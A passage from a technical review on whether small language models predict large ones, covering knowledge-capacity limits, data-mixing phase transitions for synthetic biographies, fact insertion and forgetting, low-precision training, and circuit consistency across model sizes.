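The loss nearly halves between the first two rows, but the score stays close to zero. The score also depends on the length of the answer. A model passes 50% on one-token answers when p reaches 0.5, but on ten-token answers only when p reaches 0.93. Two skills that improve at the same rate can therefore seem to appear at very different model sizes.

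Some jumps remain even with a smoother metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, scored checkpoints on MMLU and a similar Chinese test by accuracy and two continuous measures, including the probability of the correct choice. On all three, performance began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that small models trained on addition with different random seeds split into a group that did well and a group that did poorly, even under a continuous measure of error. A single run at each model size could then suggest a jump at the wrong size. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also describes abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once.

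The attribute loss in the biography experiments is continuous and also stays flat, so the plateau there is not an artifact of this kind. But in a large model, benchmark accuracy often has a flat stretch whether or not the loss does. Comparing the small and large models therefore requires measuring the loss on the answer tokens in both.

A continuous metric also makes small models more informative. On two programming benchmarks, the accuracy of Magnusson and colleagues' small models was almost no help in predicting which training data would be better. Ranking the data by the probability the models gave to the correct answer identified the better data about 80% of the time. This measure can mislead, because a model trained on more text about a subject may give higher probability to wrong answers as well as right ones. Accuracy tended to predict better for runs that used more than about a tenth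 of the target model's compute.

Even with a suitable metric, learning curves for models of different sizes may show the same change at different points in training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracks which texts contribute most to learning in models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models went through broadly similar stages, but several transitions that occurred midway through training in the larger models came later in the smaller ones. Someone who compares two sizes at the same training step could therefore mistake a late transition for a missing one.

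## Invented facts mixed into web text

Researchers can study the data gap separately from the scale gap by keeping a small model and its invented biographies and adding web text to the training data. When a model trains only on biographies, the amount it can store grows in proportion to its size, but when it trains on a mixture, it may learn almost none of them until its size or their share of the data passes a threshold.

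### Two bits per parameter

In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how many bits of knowledge a model can store. They used the same kind of invented biographies, with five independent attributes and a pronoun. There are about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so it takes 47.6 bits to specify one. The sixth attribute, the city of work, adds no bits because the employer determines it.

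The model also has to learn which of N₀ = 160 million possible names occur in the data. For a model with P parameters and a population of N people, the capacity ratio is

R = (N/P) · [log₂N₀ + log₂S₀ − (ℓₙ + ℓᵥ)/ln 2]

where S₀ is the number of combinations, ℓₙ is the average loss on a whole name, and ℓᵥ is the average loss on all of a person's attributes, both in nats. The losses subtract what the model does not know. Even a perfect model cannot predict whose biography comes next, so ℓₙ cannot fall below ln N. With a million people, a perfect model stores 7.3 bits per name and 47.6 bits of attributes per person, or 55 million bits in total. If it had 27 million parameters, R would be about 2. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, apart from small terms, a model needs at least this many bits to reach such losses on randomly generated data.

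The models had 1 million to 500 million parameters and were trained on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. After each person's facts had appeared 1,000 times, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This ratio hardly depended on depth or width, and even transformers without feed-forward layers came close to it. After 100 appearances, the ratio was only about 1 bit per parameter. It also depends on how stored knowledge is defined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which separates memorization from generalization.

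Allen-Zhu and Li predict from their result that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, more than they estimate English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. This assumes that the model sees the facts often enough and devotes its parameters to them. In their own experiments, how much a model stored also depended on the rest of its training data, even though that was synthetic too. They diluted the biographies with seven times as much "junk", biographies of 100 million other people who appeared too rarely for the model to learn much about them. After 100 exposures to the facts in the original biographies, the model stored only a twentieth as much of them as it did without junk. When the junk instead repeated facts about just 1,000 people, it did no harm.

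### Thresholds in a mixture

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, replaced the junk with real web text. They generated biographies with five attributes, using five sentence templates for each attribute, and mixed them with a large collection of educational web pages. The mixing ratio r is the share of training tokens that comes from biographies. They trained models with the Pythia architecture and counted an answer as correct only if the model reproduced the whole value.

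In the first experiment, models with 14 million to 410 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 320,000 people. At each of four mixing ratios from 0.1 to 0.4, the smaller models recalled almost nothing, but above a certain size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. This threshold was lower when biographies made up a larger share of the data.

The second experiment kept the model at 70 million parameters and varied the ratio. The table gives the average accuracy over three random seeds. Guessing from the right lists would score about 0.4%.

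| Mixing ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

A model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million people stayed near zero up to a ratio of 0.3 and reached 80% at 0.4.

A smaller share means fewer exposures, so Gu and colleagues tested whether longer training would help. They trained the 70-million-parameter model at a ratio of 0.2 for 512 billion tokens, 16 times as long as before. Accuracy was still near zero, although the model was trained on about 3,000 biographies of each person, three times as many as Allen-Zhu and Li needed to reach two bits per parameter. The 410-million-parameter model also stayed near zero after about 200 exposures.

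A simple lack of capacity can't explain this. Each person's five attributes contain about 46 bits, so 320,000 people amount to about 15 million bits. At two bits per parameter, the 70-million-parameter model could store 140 million bits.

The time needed to learn the biographies also grew much faster than their dilution. Gu and colleagues found that the number of steps the 70-million-parameter model needed to reach 40% accuracy was close to proportional to exp(1.51/r) for ratios r of 0.3 and above. On this curve, lowering the ratio from 0.4 to 0.3 makes training 3.5 times as long, although each biography appears only a quarter less often. At 0.25, the model needed more than twice as long as even this curve predicted. The experiments therefore don't show whether the model would never learn at a ratio of 0.2 or would learn after an impractically long time.

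The validation loss also changed abruptly, so the threshold is not an artifact of scoring answers as right or wrong. The 70-million-parameter model behaved similarly at three batch sizes, three learning rates and two learning-rate schedules. Gu and colleagues also found thresholds for two reasoning tasks, calculating the slope of a line and finding the largest of thirty numbers.

They then trained models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and again saw accuracy jump at a critical mixing ratio. To limit the compute needed, they cut the training data to 2 billion tokens and biographies of 20,000 people for the smaller model, and to 1 billion tokens and biographies of 10,000 people for the larger one. The larger model was trained on about one token for every seven parameters, whereas developers usually use at least twenty tokens per parameter. These runs support the prediction that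 larger models also have a threshold, but they can't show where it would lie after a full training run.

### The marginal value of capacity

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold with an idealized learner that can store M bits and uses them to minimize its average loss. Biographies and web text compete for this capacity, which is one way tasks can interfere with each other.

Suppose that all facts in the biographies are equally frequent, and let p be the probability that a random position in the biographies calls for a particular fact. Storing one more bit about the facts lowers the average loss on biographies by p bits, and so lowers the loss on the whole mixture by

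r · p

This value stays the same until the learner has stored every fact. For web text, they assume the usual scaling law, with a loss of C + A·M^(−α). Storing one more bit about web text then lowers the loss on the mixture by

(1 − r) · αA · M^(−α−1)

which gets smaller as M grows, because the learner has already picked up the most useful patterns. It makes sense to spend the next bit on facts only once the first value exceeds the second. Setting them equal gives the critical mixing ratio:

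r/(1 − r) = αA / (p · M^(α+1))

When r is small, the left side is almost equal to r, so the critical ratio is proportional to 1/M^(α+1), a power law in model size. The critical ratio is also proportional to 1/p, so if all facts are equally frequent, doubling the number of people doubles the share of biographies that the learner needs.

An example shows why the change is so abrupt. Suppose there are 320,000 biographies of 100 tokens each, or 32 million tokens in total. Storing a million bits of facts lowers the total loss by a million bits on each pass through the biographies, or 1/32 = 0.031 bits per token. For web text, take α = 0.283 and suppose a learner with room for 100 million bits has a loss 1 bit per token above the minimum C. Another million bits of capacity would lower that loss by about 0.283 · 1/100 = 0.0028 bits per token. With ten times the capacity, the loss above C is 0.52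 bits per token, and another million bits would lower it by only 0.00015.

If biographies make up 2% of the mixture, the values of the next million bits are as follows.

| Capacity | Value if spent on facts | Value if spent on web text | Critical mixing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million bits | 0.00063 | 0.0028 | 8.3% |
| 1 billion bits | 0.00063 | 0.00014 | 0.5% |

The smaller learner memorizes none of the biographies, while the larger one memorizes them all. At this ratio, the two values are equal at a capacity of about 320 million bits. Above that, all extra capacity goes to the facts, which take up only 15 million bits, so increasing capacity by about 5%, to 335 million bits, takes a learner from memorizing none of them to memorizing all of them.

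The same calculation explains why the result for biographies alone showed no threshold. Without web text, the model has nothing more valuable to store, so each extra bit of capacity goes to facts from the start.

The theory leaves out how long learning takes, which also matters. In Allen-Zhu and Li's junk experiment, an ideal learner would store the useful people first, because each junk person appears so rarely. The real model moved in this direction with more training. After 100 exposures, it stored 20 times less than a model trained without junk. After 1,000 exposures, it stored 1.3 times less than the junk-free model had stored after 100. But putting a special token in front of every useful biography cut the loss after 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The token does not make any fact more frequent, so a theory based only on frequency and capacity cannot explain why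 it helps so much.

### Testing the power law

To test the exponent, Gu and colleagues gave 10,000 people very unequal frequencies and mixed their biographies into web text at a ratio of 0.01. For each model size M, they looked for the frequency below which accuracy dropped under 80%. Under the theory, this threshold should be proportional to 1/M^(α+1). In a separate measurement, they used the loss on web text to estimate α at 0.283, so the predicted exponent was 1.283. The observed exponent was 1.152.

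This is good agreement for a theory with so many simplifications, and one measurement predicted another without any adjustment, but it is too imprecise for a long extrapolation. If a model grows a hundredfold, an exponent of 1.283 implies that it can learn facts 368 times as rare, while 1.152 implies 201 times, a difference of a factor of 1.8.

More surprisingly, the theory predicts that a model below the threshold should learn more facts if some of the people are removed from the dataset. If fewer people share the same number of biography tokens, each person appears more often and the critical ratio falls. Gu and colleagues tested this with the 410-million model at a ratio of 0.2. Accuracy was 0.4% with biographies of all 1.28 million people, 23.5% with a quarter of them, 37.5% with half, 39.8% with 56% and 1.2% with 62.5%. This result would have been hard to guess without the theory, so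 it is better evidence than another fitted curve. It still does not establish capacity as the cause, because more frequent facts might also be easier to learn for other reasons.

The same method worked on real facts. Gu and colleagues collected the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 Wikipedia biographies, added ten paraphrases of each, and continued training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on a mixture with a mixing ratio of 0.1. They tested whether the model could give each person's year and month of birth. Keeping only a random half of the biographies quadrupled the number of dates the model learned. They also tried adding short entries with only the name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the total share the same. When the short entries amounted to 30% of the original biographies' length, the model learned 20 times as many dates.

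Their last test used public models that were already trained and PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about facts from Wikidata. Page views of the matching Wikipedia articles give a rough idea of how often each fact appears on the web. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects, and the minimum popularity needed fell roughly as a power law in model size. The slopes differed between families. When the researchers used this relationship in reverse to estimate the size of GPT-4, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. The direction of the effect holds for real facts in large models, but a forecast of its size can be off by several times. Page views are also only a proxy for frequency, and the trend would fit any explanation in which larger models learn rare facts more easily.

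Facts in real collections appear at many frequencies, and each has its own threshold. Gu and colleagues therefore expect no single jump when a developer adds a source such as all of Wikipedia. A developer who uses a small model to choose data may see no benefit from a source that a larger model would learn from. In the OLMo 2 models, less than 5% of the tokens came from knowledge-dense sources and less than 0.1% from Wikipedia, so a test with a small model could easily fall below the threshold.

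### Facts inserted into an existing model

Another kind of experiment starts with a large model already trained on a lot of web text. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took checkpoints of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion training tokens. They resumed training on the original data and inserted 120 invented passages, on subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. Of these passages, 40 appeared ten times in the same words, 40 appeared ten times in different words, and 40 appeared only once. Repetitions came 100 steps apart, and after the last one, training continued for another 1,500 steps without the invented passages.

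After every training step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to phrases from the passages. Some test sentences copied the original wording, some paraphrased it, and some required combining several statements. On all three kinds, the probability jumped right after the model read a passage and then declined until the next exposure. The gains accumulated over repeated exposures because the model still had part of the previous gain when it next read the passage.

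Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. In the 7-billion-parameter model from the middle of training, each tenfold increase in the number of steps since the last exposure removed about a quarter of the original gain on exact wording. Extrapolating this trend suggests that the gain would disappear after about 100 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues infer that a model can never learn a fact whose appearances are further apart than this, and call the limit the learnability threshold. The extrapolation is long, since they tracked forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens.

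At the rate measured here, forgetting is far too slow to explain why small models learn nothing from a mixture below the critical ratio. In the runs with 320,000 people and a mixing ratio of 0.2, each person appeared about once in 160 million tokens, hundreds of times more often than this limit requires. Forgetting could explain the threshold only if a 70-million-parameter model, trained from scratch at a higher learning rate, forgets far faster than OLMo does. Researchers could test this by repeating the insertion experiment on small models just below and just above the critical ratio.

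### Does gradual learning conflict with a plateau?

The OLMo models learned something from a single exposure, whereas a new model in the biography experiments learns only after a plateau. The two results are compatible if the plateau lasts only until the attention patterns for recall have formed. Even the earliest OLMo checkpoint had been trained on about 170 billion tokens, which was probably enough to form them.

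However, Chang and colleagues did not study the very beginning of training, so their results don't show whether OLMo ever went through a plateau. One weak hint that it did is that learning was much less stable in the youngest 1-billion-parameter checkpoint than in the older ones or in the 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest that a model may need a certain amount of training before it can learn facts reliably, and that a small model may need more than a large one. But the curves fluctuated a lot, whereas the biography experiments would lead one to expect flat curves.

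The measurements also differ. A passage about the government of Mars repeats its unusual names many times, so training on it makes those names more probable in any similar sentence, even if the model has not learned who did what. The no-knowledge baseline in the biography experiments excludes this kind of progress, but the OLMo experiment has no equivalent. Such an effect is plausible. *FICTIONALQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture with 5% invented web documents, and some of its results suggest that the models picked up the general character of the documents instead of individual facts.

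A fair test would insert biographies into a large model's training data at intervals from the start of training and compare the loss with the baseline. Chang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model gained no more from an exposure after 1.5 trillion tokens than after 170 billion, so any plateau would have to end before 170 billion.

Newer insertion experiments show that the effect of varied wording is also hard to predict from biographies. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained OLMo-2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters on real papers, court opinions and medical cases that the models had not seen before. Paraphrases helped only at smaller batch sizes. Explaining the same material in other forms, such as a blog post or a textbook chapter, worked better than paraphrasing at the same number of tokens. The 1-billion model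 gained little from this, but the advantage appeared at 7 billion parameters and grew with size. Someone who tested only a small model would therefore have misjudged which text is worth writing.

Short statements of facts are not always the best training data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw the least improvement in question answering when they trained on structured lists of facts, whereas the short entries in the Wikipedia experiment helped a great deal. This is probably because those entries supplemented full paragraphs in eleven different wordings, while the lists replaced the full documents.

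### Rare facts in four-bit training

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of data is in *What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), a study of numerical precision. Developers can make training cheaper by rounding the numbers in matrix multiplications to 4 bits instead of 16, and they usually judge the result by the loss. Lu and Zhang asked whether a model trained this way learns rare facts as efficiently as one trained at 16 bits. They simulated NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia, in models with about 40 million parameters.

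Lu and Zhang divided invented people into nine equal groups. Each person in the first group appeared once in the training data, each person in the second appeared twice, and the number kept doubling up to 256 in the ninth. The model trained either on biographies alone or on a billion tokens, of which 7.2% were biographies of 20,000 people and the rest was web text. For each level of recall, Lu and Zhang calculated how many times more exposures the 4-bit model needed than the 16-bit model. The exposure counts in the table are averages over six seeds.

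| | Biographies alone | Mixed into web text |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures needed, relative to 16-bit training | 1.32 | 1.52 |
| Same, with both models tested in 16-bit | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| Same as the first row, but at equal validation loss | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Increase in validation loss | 0.5% | 2% |

The effect had the same direction with pure biographies and with the mixture, for every seed. In the first row it looks clearly larger with web text, but part of that difference comes from rounding errors during the test. When both models are tested in 16-bit, the effect is nearly the same size in the two settings. For this question, an experiment on biographies alone would have correctly predicted the direction of the effect in the mixture and given a fair estimate of its size.

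Training on biographies alone would have been much less useful for predicting how many exposures a fact needs. With web text, the models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and recall rose mostly between 10 and 100 exposures. On biographies alone, by the end of training, the 4-bit model lagged most on facts seen two to four times and had almost caught up on those seen 32 times or more. The settings also differed in vocabulary and amount of training, so web text may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, a ratio between two training methods stayed about the same when the data changed, even though the whole learning curve shifted.

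Validation loss did not show the problem in either setting, but for different reasons. In the pure setting, the validation biographies followed the training frequencies, so half of the attribute tokens belonged to people seen 256 times, whom both models knew. The gap in attribute loss was 0.32 nats when every fact counted equally, but 0.04 when frequent facts counted more. In the mixture, the validation set was ordinary web text with none of the invented people in it. A developer who looks only at validation loss would have the same problem as in the mixture, and reweighting the existing test tokens would not solve it. The test set would have to include rare facts whose training frequency is known.

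Lu and Zhang tried to repair the damage by adapting Nvidia's published training recipe, which keeps some layers at higher precision. On biographies alone, the recipe removed 42% of the extra exposures needed, measured on a logarithmic scale. The benefit was less clear in the mixture with web text, where the estimate was 12%, with an interval from −75% to 45% over three seeds. The recipe might therefore help about as much in the mixture as on biographies alone, or it might make things worse.

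Lu and Zhang also switched some models to 16-bit for the last fifth of training on biographies alone. About half of the deficit remained for facts that appeared only after the switch, so the models had evidently become slower at learning new facts as well as missing some earlier ones. One explanation they consider is that 4-bit training delays the attention circuits that recall depends on. Replacing the attention patterns, as in the biography experiments, could test this. Their largest model has under 100 million parameters. In the pure setting, its cost at equal loss rose from 1.05 to 1.22 as they increased training from 0.7 to 2.3 tokens per parameter. The number of facts grew at the same time, so it is unclear which increase caused the rise, or whether it would continue in the much longer runs of large models.

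## Extrapolating from a shared mechanism

Researchers often justify a forecast from a small model by arguing that large models work in the same way. Spelled out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The small model solves the task by the same mechanism as large models.
2. Small and large models acquire this mechanism in the same way.
3. The small model's learning dynamics therefore carry over to large models.

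Zucchet and colleagues use the first premise to justify their use of invented biographies. The second premise needs separate evidence because it is about how models develop during training, while the first is about finished models. Two models could end up with the same circuit even if it formed abruptly in one and gradually in the other.

### Recall circuits in pretrained models

Work on models trained on ordinary text supports the first premise in outline. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) tests two steps of the recall circuit, in which information about the subject builds up and attention then extracts the attribute. In successful extractions, the right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's representation favored, but first in the output of attention. Attention therefore selects the attribute rather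 than passing on one that already dominates the representation. Replacing the subject's representation with a version from an early layer, before much information had built up, made extraction succeed up to 50% less often.

At least half of the extractions still worked after this replacement, so pretrained models can also recall facts without most of the build-up. The attribute may already be present in the early layers, or attention may find it at other words in the sentence. The biography model's mechanism is therefore probably similar to that of pretrained models, but simpler.

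The biography experiments also give a reason to doubt the second premise. Within a few hundred steps, the model formed the attention that gathers the parts of a name, whereas the attention that extracts attributes developed during the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the name-gathering attention may have formed so early because of their data, in which recognizing the name also helps to predict the next sentence template. If so, a model trained on web text could develop the same two kinds of attention on a different schedule.

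The attention patterns also got worse before they improved. Those from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse for learning the facts than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the model attended mostly to the words that indicate the type of attribute and gave little attention to the name. Someone who studied only the finished circuit would not see this early decline.

### Two algorithms for one sum

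Networks can learn to solve even a very simple task in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. The networks often represented the numbers as points on a circle, but they appeared to use the circle in two different ways.

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, as one does when reading a clock. This requires multiplication, which attention can provide. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions and checks which slice of the disc it falls in. On a clock face, the pairs (1, 3), (12, 4) and (7, 9) all add up to 4. The first two pairs have midpoints in the direction of 2, and the third has its midpoint in the opposite direction, toward 8. The network can treat opposite directions alike by taking an absolute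 value, which is easy for a feed-forward layer.

Write w for the angle between neighboring numbers, a and b for the inputs, and c for a possible answer. The two algorithms give c the scores

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The additional factor in the Pizza score is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the center and could belong to any slice. Networks compensate by using several circles, each with different opposite pairs.

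Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed and uniform. When they kept only one circle in the fixed-attention model, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its outputs and the Clock formula 75%. That model's accuracy dropped to zero for certain differences between a and b, while the standard model's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

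They then blended the two designs, using a setting that ranged from 0 (uniform attention) to 1 (ordinary attention). As the setting increased, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher setting. At some intermediate settings, a narrow model would therefore use Clock and a wide model Pizza, although both add perfectly. Ordinary transformers correspond to a setting of 1, so this does not show that widening an ordinary transformer changes its algorithm. Representations also differed with depth. About 34% of the one-layer models that solved the task had circular representations by a strict criterion, compared with 6 to 12% of models with two to four layers.

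Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms. They examined the models that Zhong and colleagues had trained, looking at groups of first-layer neurons that respond to the same circle. In both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the disc that the Pizza algorithm uses. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a common scheme at a more abstract level. Each group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly equal intervals, such as every fourth number, and the network identifies the sum by combining several groups with different intervals.

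Whether two models share "the same" mechanism therefore depends on the level of detail. The abstract scheme is enough to predict that a new network will develop features that repeat at regular intervals, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the details on which the two models differed. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that the architecture can change the representation itself. In a network that receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, the points formed the surface of a ring, which takes four dimensions to describe. Anyone arguing from a shared mechanism should specify the level at which it is shared and use it only for predictions at that level.

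### Circuits across model sizes

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways circuits in two models can correspond. They can do the same job, sit at similar positions, develop at similar times, connect to other components in similar ways, or occupy similar regions of weight space. The first premise is mostly about what circuits do and how they connect to other components, and the second is about when they develop.

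Trott tested two of these by tracking attention heads that attend mainly to the preceding token. (Each layer has several heads, each with its own attention pattern.) The study covered four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds per size. The heads emerged in all four sizes after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention across sizes, seeds and checkpoints. Larger models developed these heads earlier and faster, and the heads' attention to the preceding token reached a higher peak. The heads' positions were less consistent. This is good evidence for the second premise, but only for one of the simplest things a head can do.

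In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied more complex circuits in Pythia models over 300 billion training tokens. They defined a circuit as the smallest set of connections that preserves at least 80% of a model's performance on a task. In the task they analyzed most closely, the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others use this to shift attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name.

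Models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters all used versions of this algorithm. In models of every size, the heads that copy the name appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, around or just before the time the model learned the task. The algorithm also remained stable while its parts changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying the name after 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, but the model continued to solve the task in the same way. A prediction about the algorithm can therefore be correct even when a prediction about a particular head would fail.

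Larger models used more components, and the smallest of these models lacked one type of head that the others used to detect the repeated name. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the task fastest, while the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models learned it at about the same pace as the 160-million model. Extrapolating the trend from the small models would have led to the wrong prediction that the largest would learn fastest.

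All Pythia models are trained on the same data, which may be why they learn tasks at such similar times. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn tasks in order of how often they are useful, so the same text would produce a similar schedule at every model size. If this is right, a small model trained on real text can help predict when a circuit will form, but one trained on synthetic data cannot, because the experimenter has changed how often each task is useful. Tigges and colleagues also warn that their four tasks are simple and that harder ones may allow more varied algorithms. None of their tasks involves recalling facts about individual people.

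### The extrapolator's circle

These studies compare small and large models by examining both. But if researchers can show that the small model resembles the large one only by tracing how the large one learned, they already know what they wanted to predict from the small one. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science.

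Steel replies that one need only compare the stages of the process where the model and its target are likely to differ in ways that matter. His main example, recounted in Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, is whether aflatoxins, which are poisons produced by mold, cause cancer in humans. They cause it in rats, but researchers had not found the effect in mice, and deliberately exposing people would be unethical. People exposed to aflatoxin had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which can itself cause the disease.

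Researchers therefore compared how the three species break down the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed a type of mutation found in exposed rats. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better guide to humans without observing the whole path from poison to tumor in a person.

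Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains why a partial comparison can be enough. Suppose that a cause C produces an outcome Y through a chain of stages:

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

If C can affect Y only through E, researchers can check whether changing C changes E in the target. If it does, any differences at the earlier stages were too small to block the effect. This supports the claim that C matters for Y but does not show how much, because the strength of each link can still differ between the model and the target.

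Khosrowi also argues that the method is less useful for predicting something that has not happened yet. With aflatoxin, both the exposure and the cancers had already occurred in humans, and the question was whether one had caused the other. But suppose a government wants to know whether free mosquito nets would reduce malaria in a region that has never had them. The effect depends on whether people hang the nets properly or use them for fishing, and existing data from the region can't show which they would do. Handing out nets there would answer the question directly and make the earlier study unnecessary. As a partial solution, Khosrowi suggests testing components separately, such as whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes, and asking people what they would do with a net.

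A developer planning a large training run is in the same position as this government, because the run does not exist yet. Explaining a plateau in a finished model would be more like the aflatoxin case. But language models are easier to study than villages, because researchers can insert a synthetic task into the training data of medium-sized models and measure individual stages. They still have to decide which stages to compare. For a task learned in isolation, an obvious candidate is competition from everything else in the training text.

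### A regression model of competing tasks

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft et al., 2026) develops a theory of this competition in a toy model and then tests it in language models. The toy model learns a mixture of linear regression tasks, where task k makes up a share πₖ of the training examples. The correct output for task k depends on several independent features of the input, and the strength λₖⱼ of feature j is the amount that ignoring it adds to the loss on that task. The model has width N. It first compresses the input into N numbers, which all tasks share, and then computes each task's answer from them.

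No two tasks share a feature, so a network of width N can keep N features in total. Its average loss is the sum of πₖλₖⱼ over all the features it leaves out, which means that the best network keeps the N features with the largest values of

uₖⱼ = πₖ · λₖⱼ

or frequency times strength. In an invented example, a common task makes up 92% of the data and a rare one 8%, and each has four features with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16.

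| Strength | Value in the common task | Value in the rare task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.920 | 0.080 |
| 1/4 | 0.230 | 0.020 |
| 1/9 | 0.102 | 0.009 |
| 1/16 | 0.058 | 0.005 |

The three largest values all belong to the common task, so a network of width 3 learns nothing about the rare one. The fourth largest is 0.080, so at width 4 the network adds the rare task's main feature, which removes about 70% of the loss on that task. More data from the same mixture would not help the width-3 network, but raising the rare task's share above 10% of the examples would, because its main feature would then displace the common task's third feature. The rule resembles the capacity threshold for biographies mixed into web text.

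This rule describes the best possible network. Huang and colleagues also analyze how training gets there, starting with a single unit that two tasks compete for. An example of the rare task turns the unit slightly toward that task, and each later example of the common task turns it back. After G common examples, the remaining share of the rare task's contribution is approximately

e^(−2ηG)

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, 82% remains after 10 common examples but only 14% after 100. The unit can thus keep learning and forgetting the rare task indefinitely.

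Wider networks escape this cycle because they can learn the common tasks almost completely. Huang and colleagues prove that the common tasks' combined gradient, which determines the update, is at most proportional to √δ, where δ is the part of those tasks that the network has not yet learned. As δ shrinks, the updates that would erase the rare task get smaller too.

In simulations with 32 tasks, the losses matched the rule for frequency and strength. Tasks that did not fit into a network's width stayed unlearned even when the researchers trained it ten times longer, for a million steps. In another simulation, they withheld the rarest task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then presented all the missed examples in one batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks lost nearly everything they had learned about the task between these batches, while wide ones retained enough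 for later batches to build on.

### The same predictions in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained five OLMo models, labelled 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B by approximate parameter count, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted short synthetic examples into the text at controlled frequencies. Each example paired two tokens, drawn from a set of 100, with an answer. Every token in the set had a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the answer indicated whether the first value was smaller than the second. In the addition task, it was the token for their sum modulo 100. They reserved half of the 10,000 possible pairs for testing, so a model could answer those only if it had learned the hidden values.

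The models' behavior matched the theory. Larger models learned rarer versions of both tasks, and models learned frequent tasks before rare ones. In the addition task, only the larger models solved the test pairs, and only when the task appeared at the higher frequencies. They did so after the delay known as grokking.

Frequency also determined whether small models were a good guide to large ones, and the toy model had correctly predicted where small language models would fail. Huang and colleagues compared models at points where they had the same loss on general text. When the comparison task appeared about 10 to 100 times per batch of 4 million tokens, task loss followed roughly the same path for all model sizes. When it appeared once per batch, the smaller models followed the larger ones at first, then diverged one after another and stopped improving at different levels.

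The spacing of the examples also mattered. Inserting 100 examples every 100 batches led to a higher loss on the task than inserting one in every batch, although the total number was the same. This is stronger evidence for the theory than the effect of size, because an informed person could have guessed that larger models learn rarer tasks but would be less likely to guess the effect of spacing. Forgetting could explain the result, but bunching the examples also produces fewer separate updates, which could slow learning by itself. However, larger models did retain more between insertions of what they had learned, as the theory predicts.

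The second level of evidence is the models' internal representations. For the comparison task, the researchers found a single direction in the first layer that encodes token order. When they replaced an input's position along this direction with another input's, the model's answer changed accordingly in 96% of cases, so the model used this direction to answer. For the addition task, they looked for the repeating features known from small networks that do modular addition. Larger models and models trained on more frequent examples developed the features of both tasks faster.

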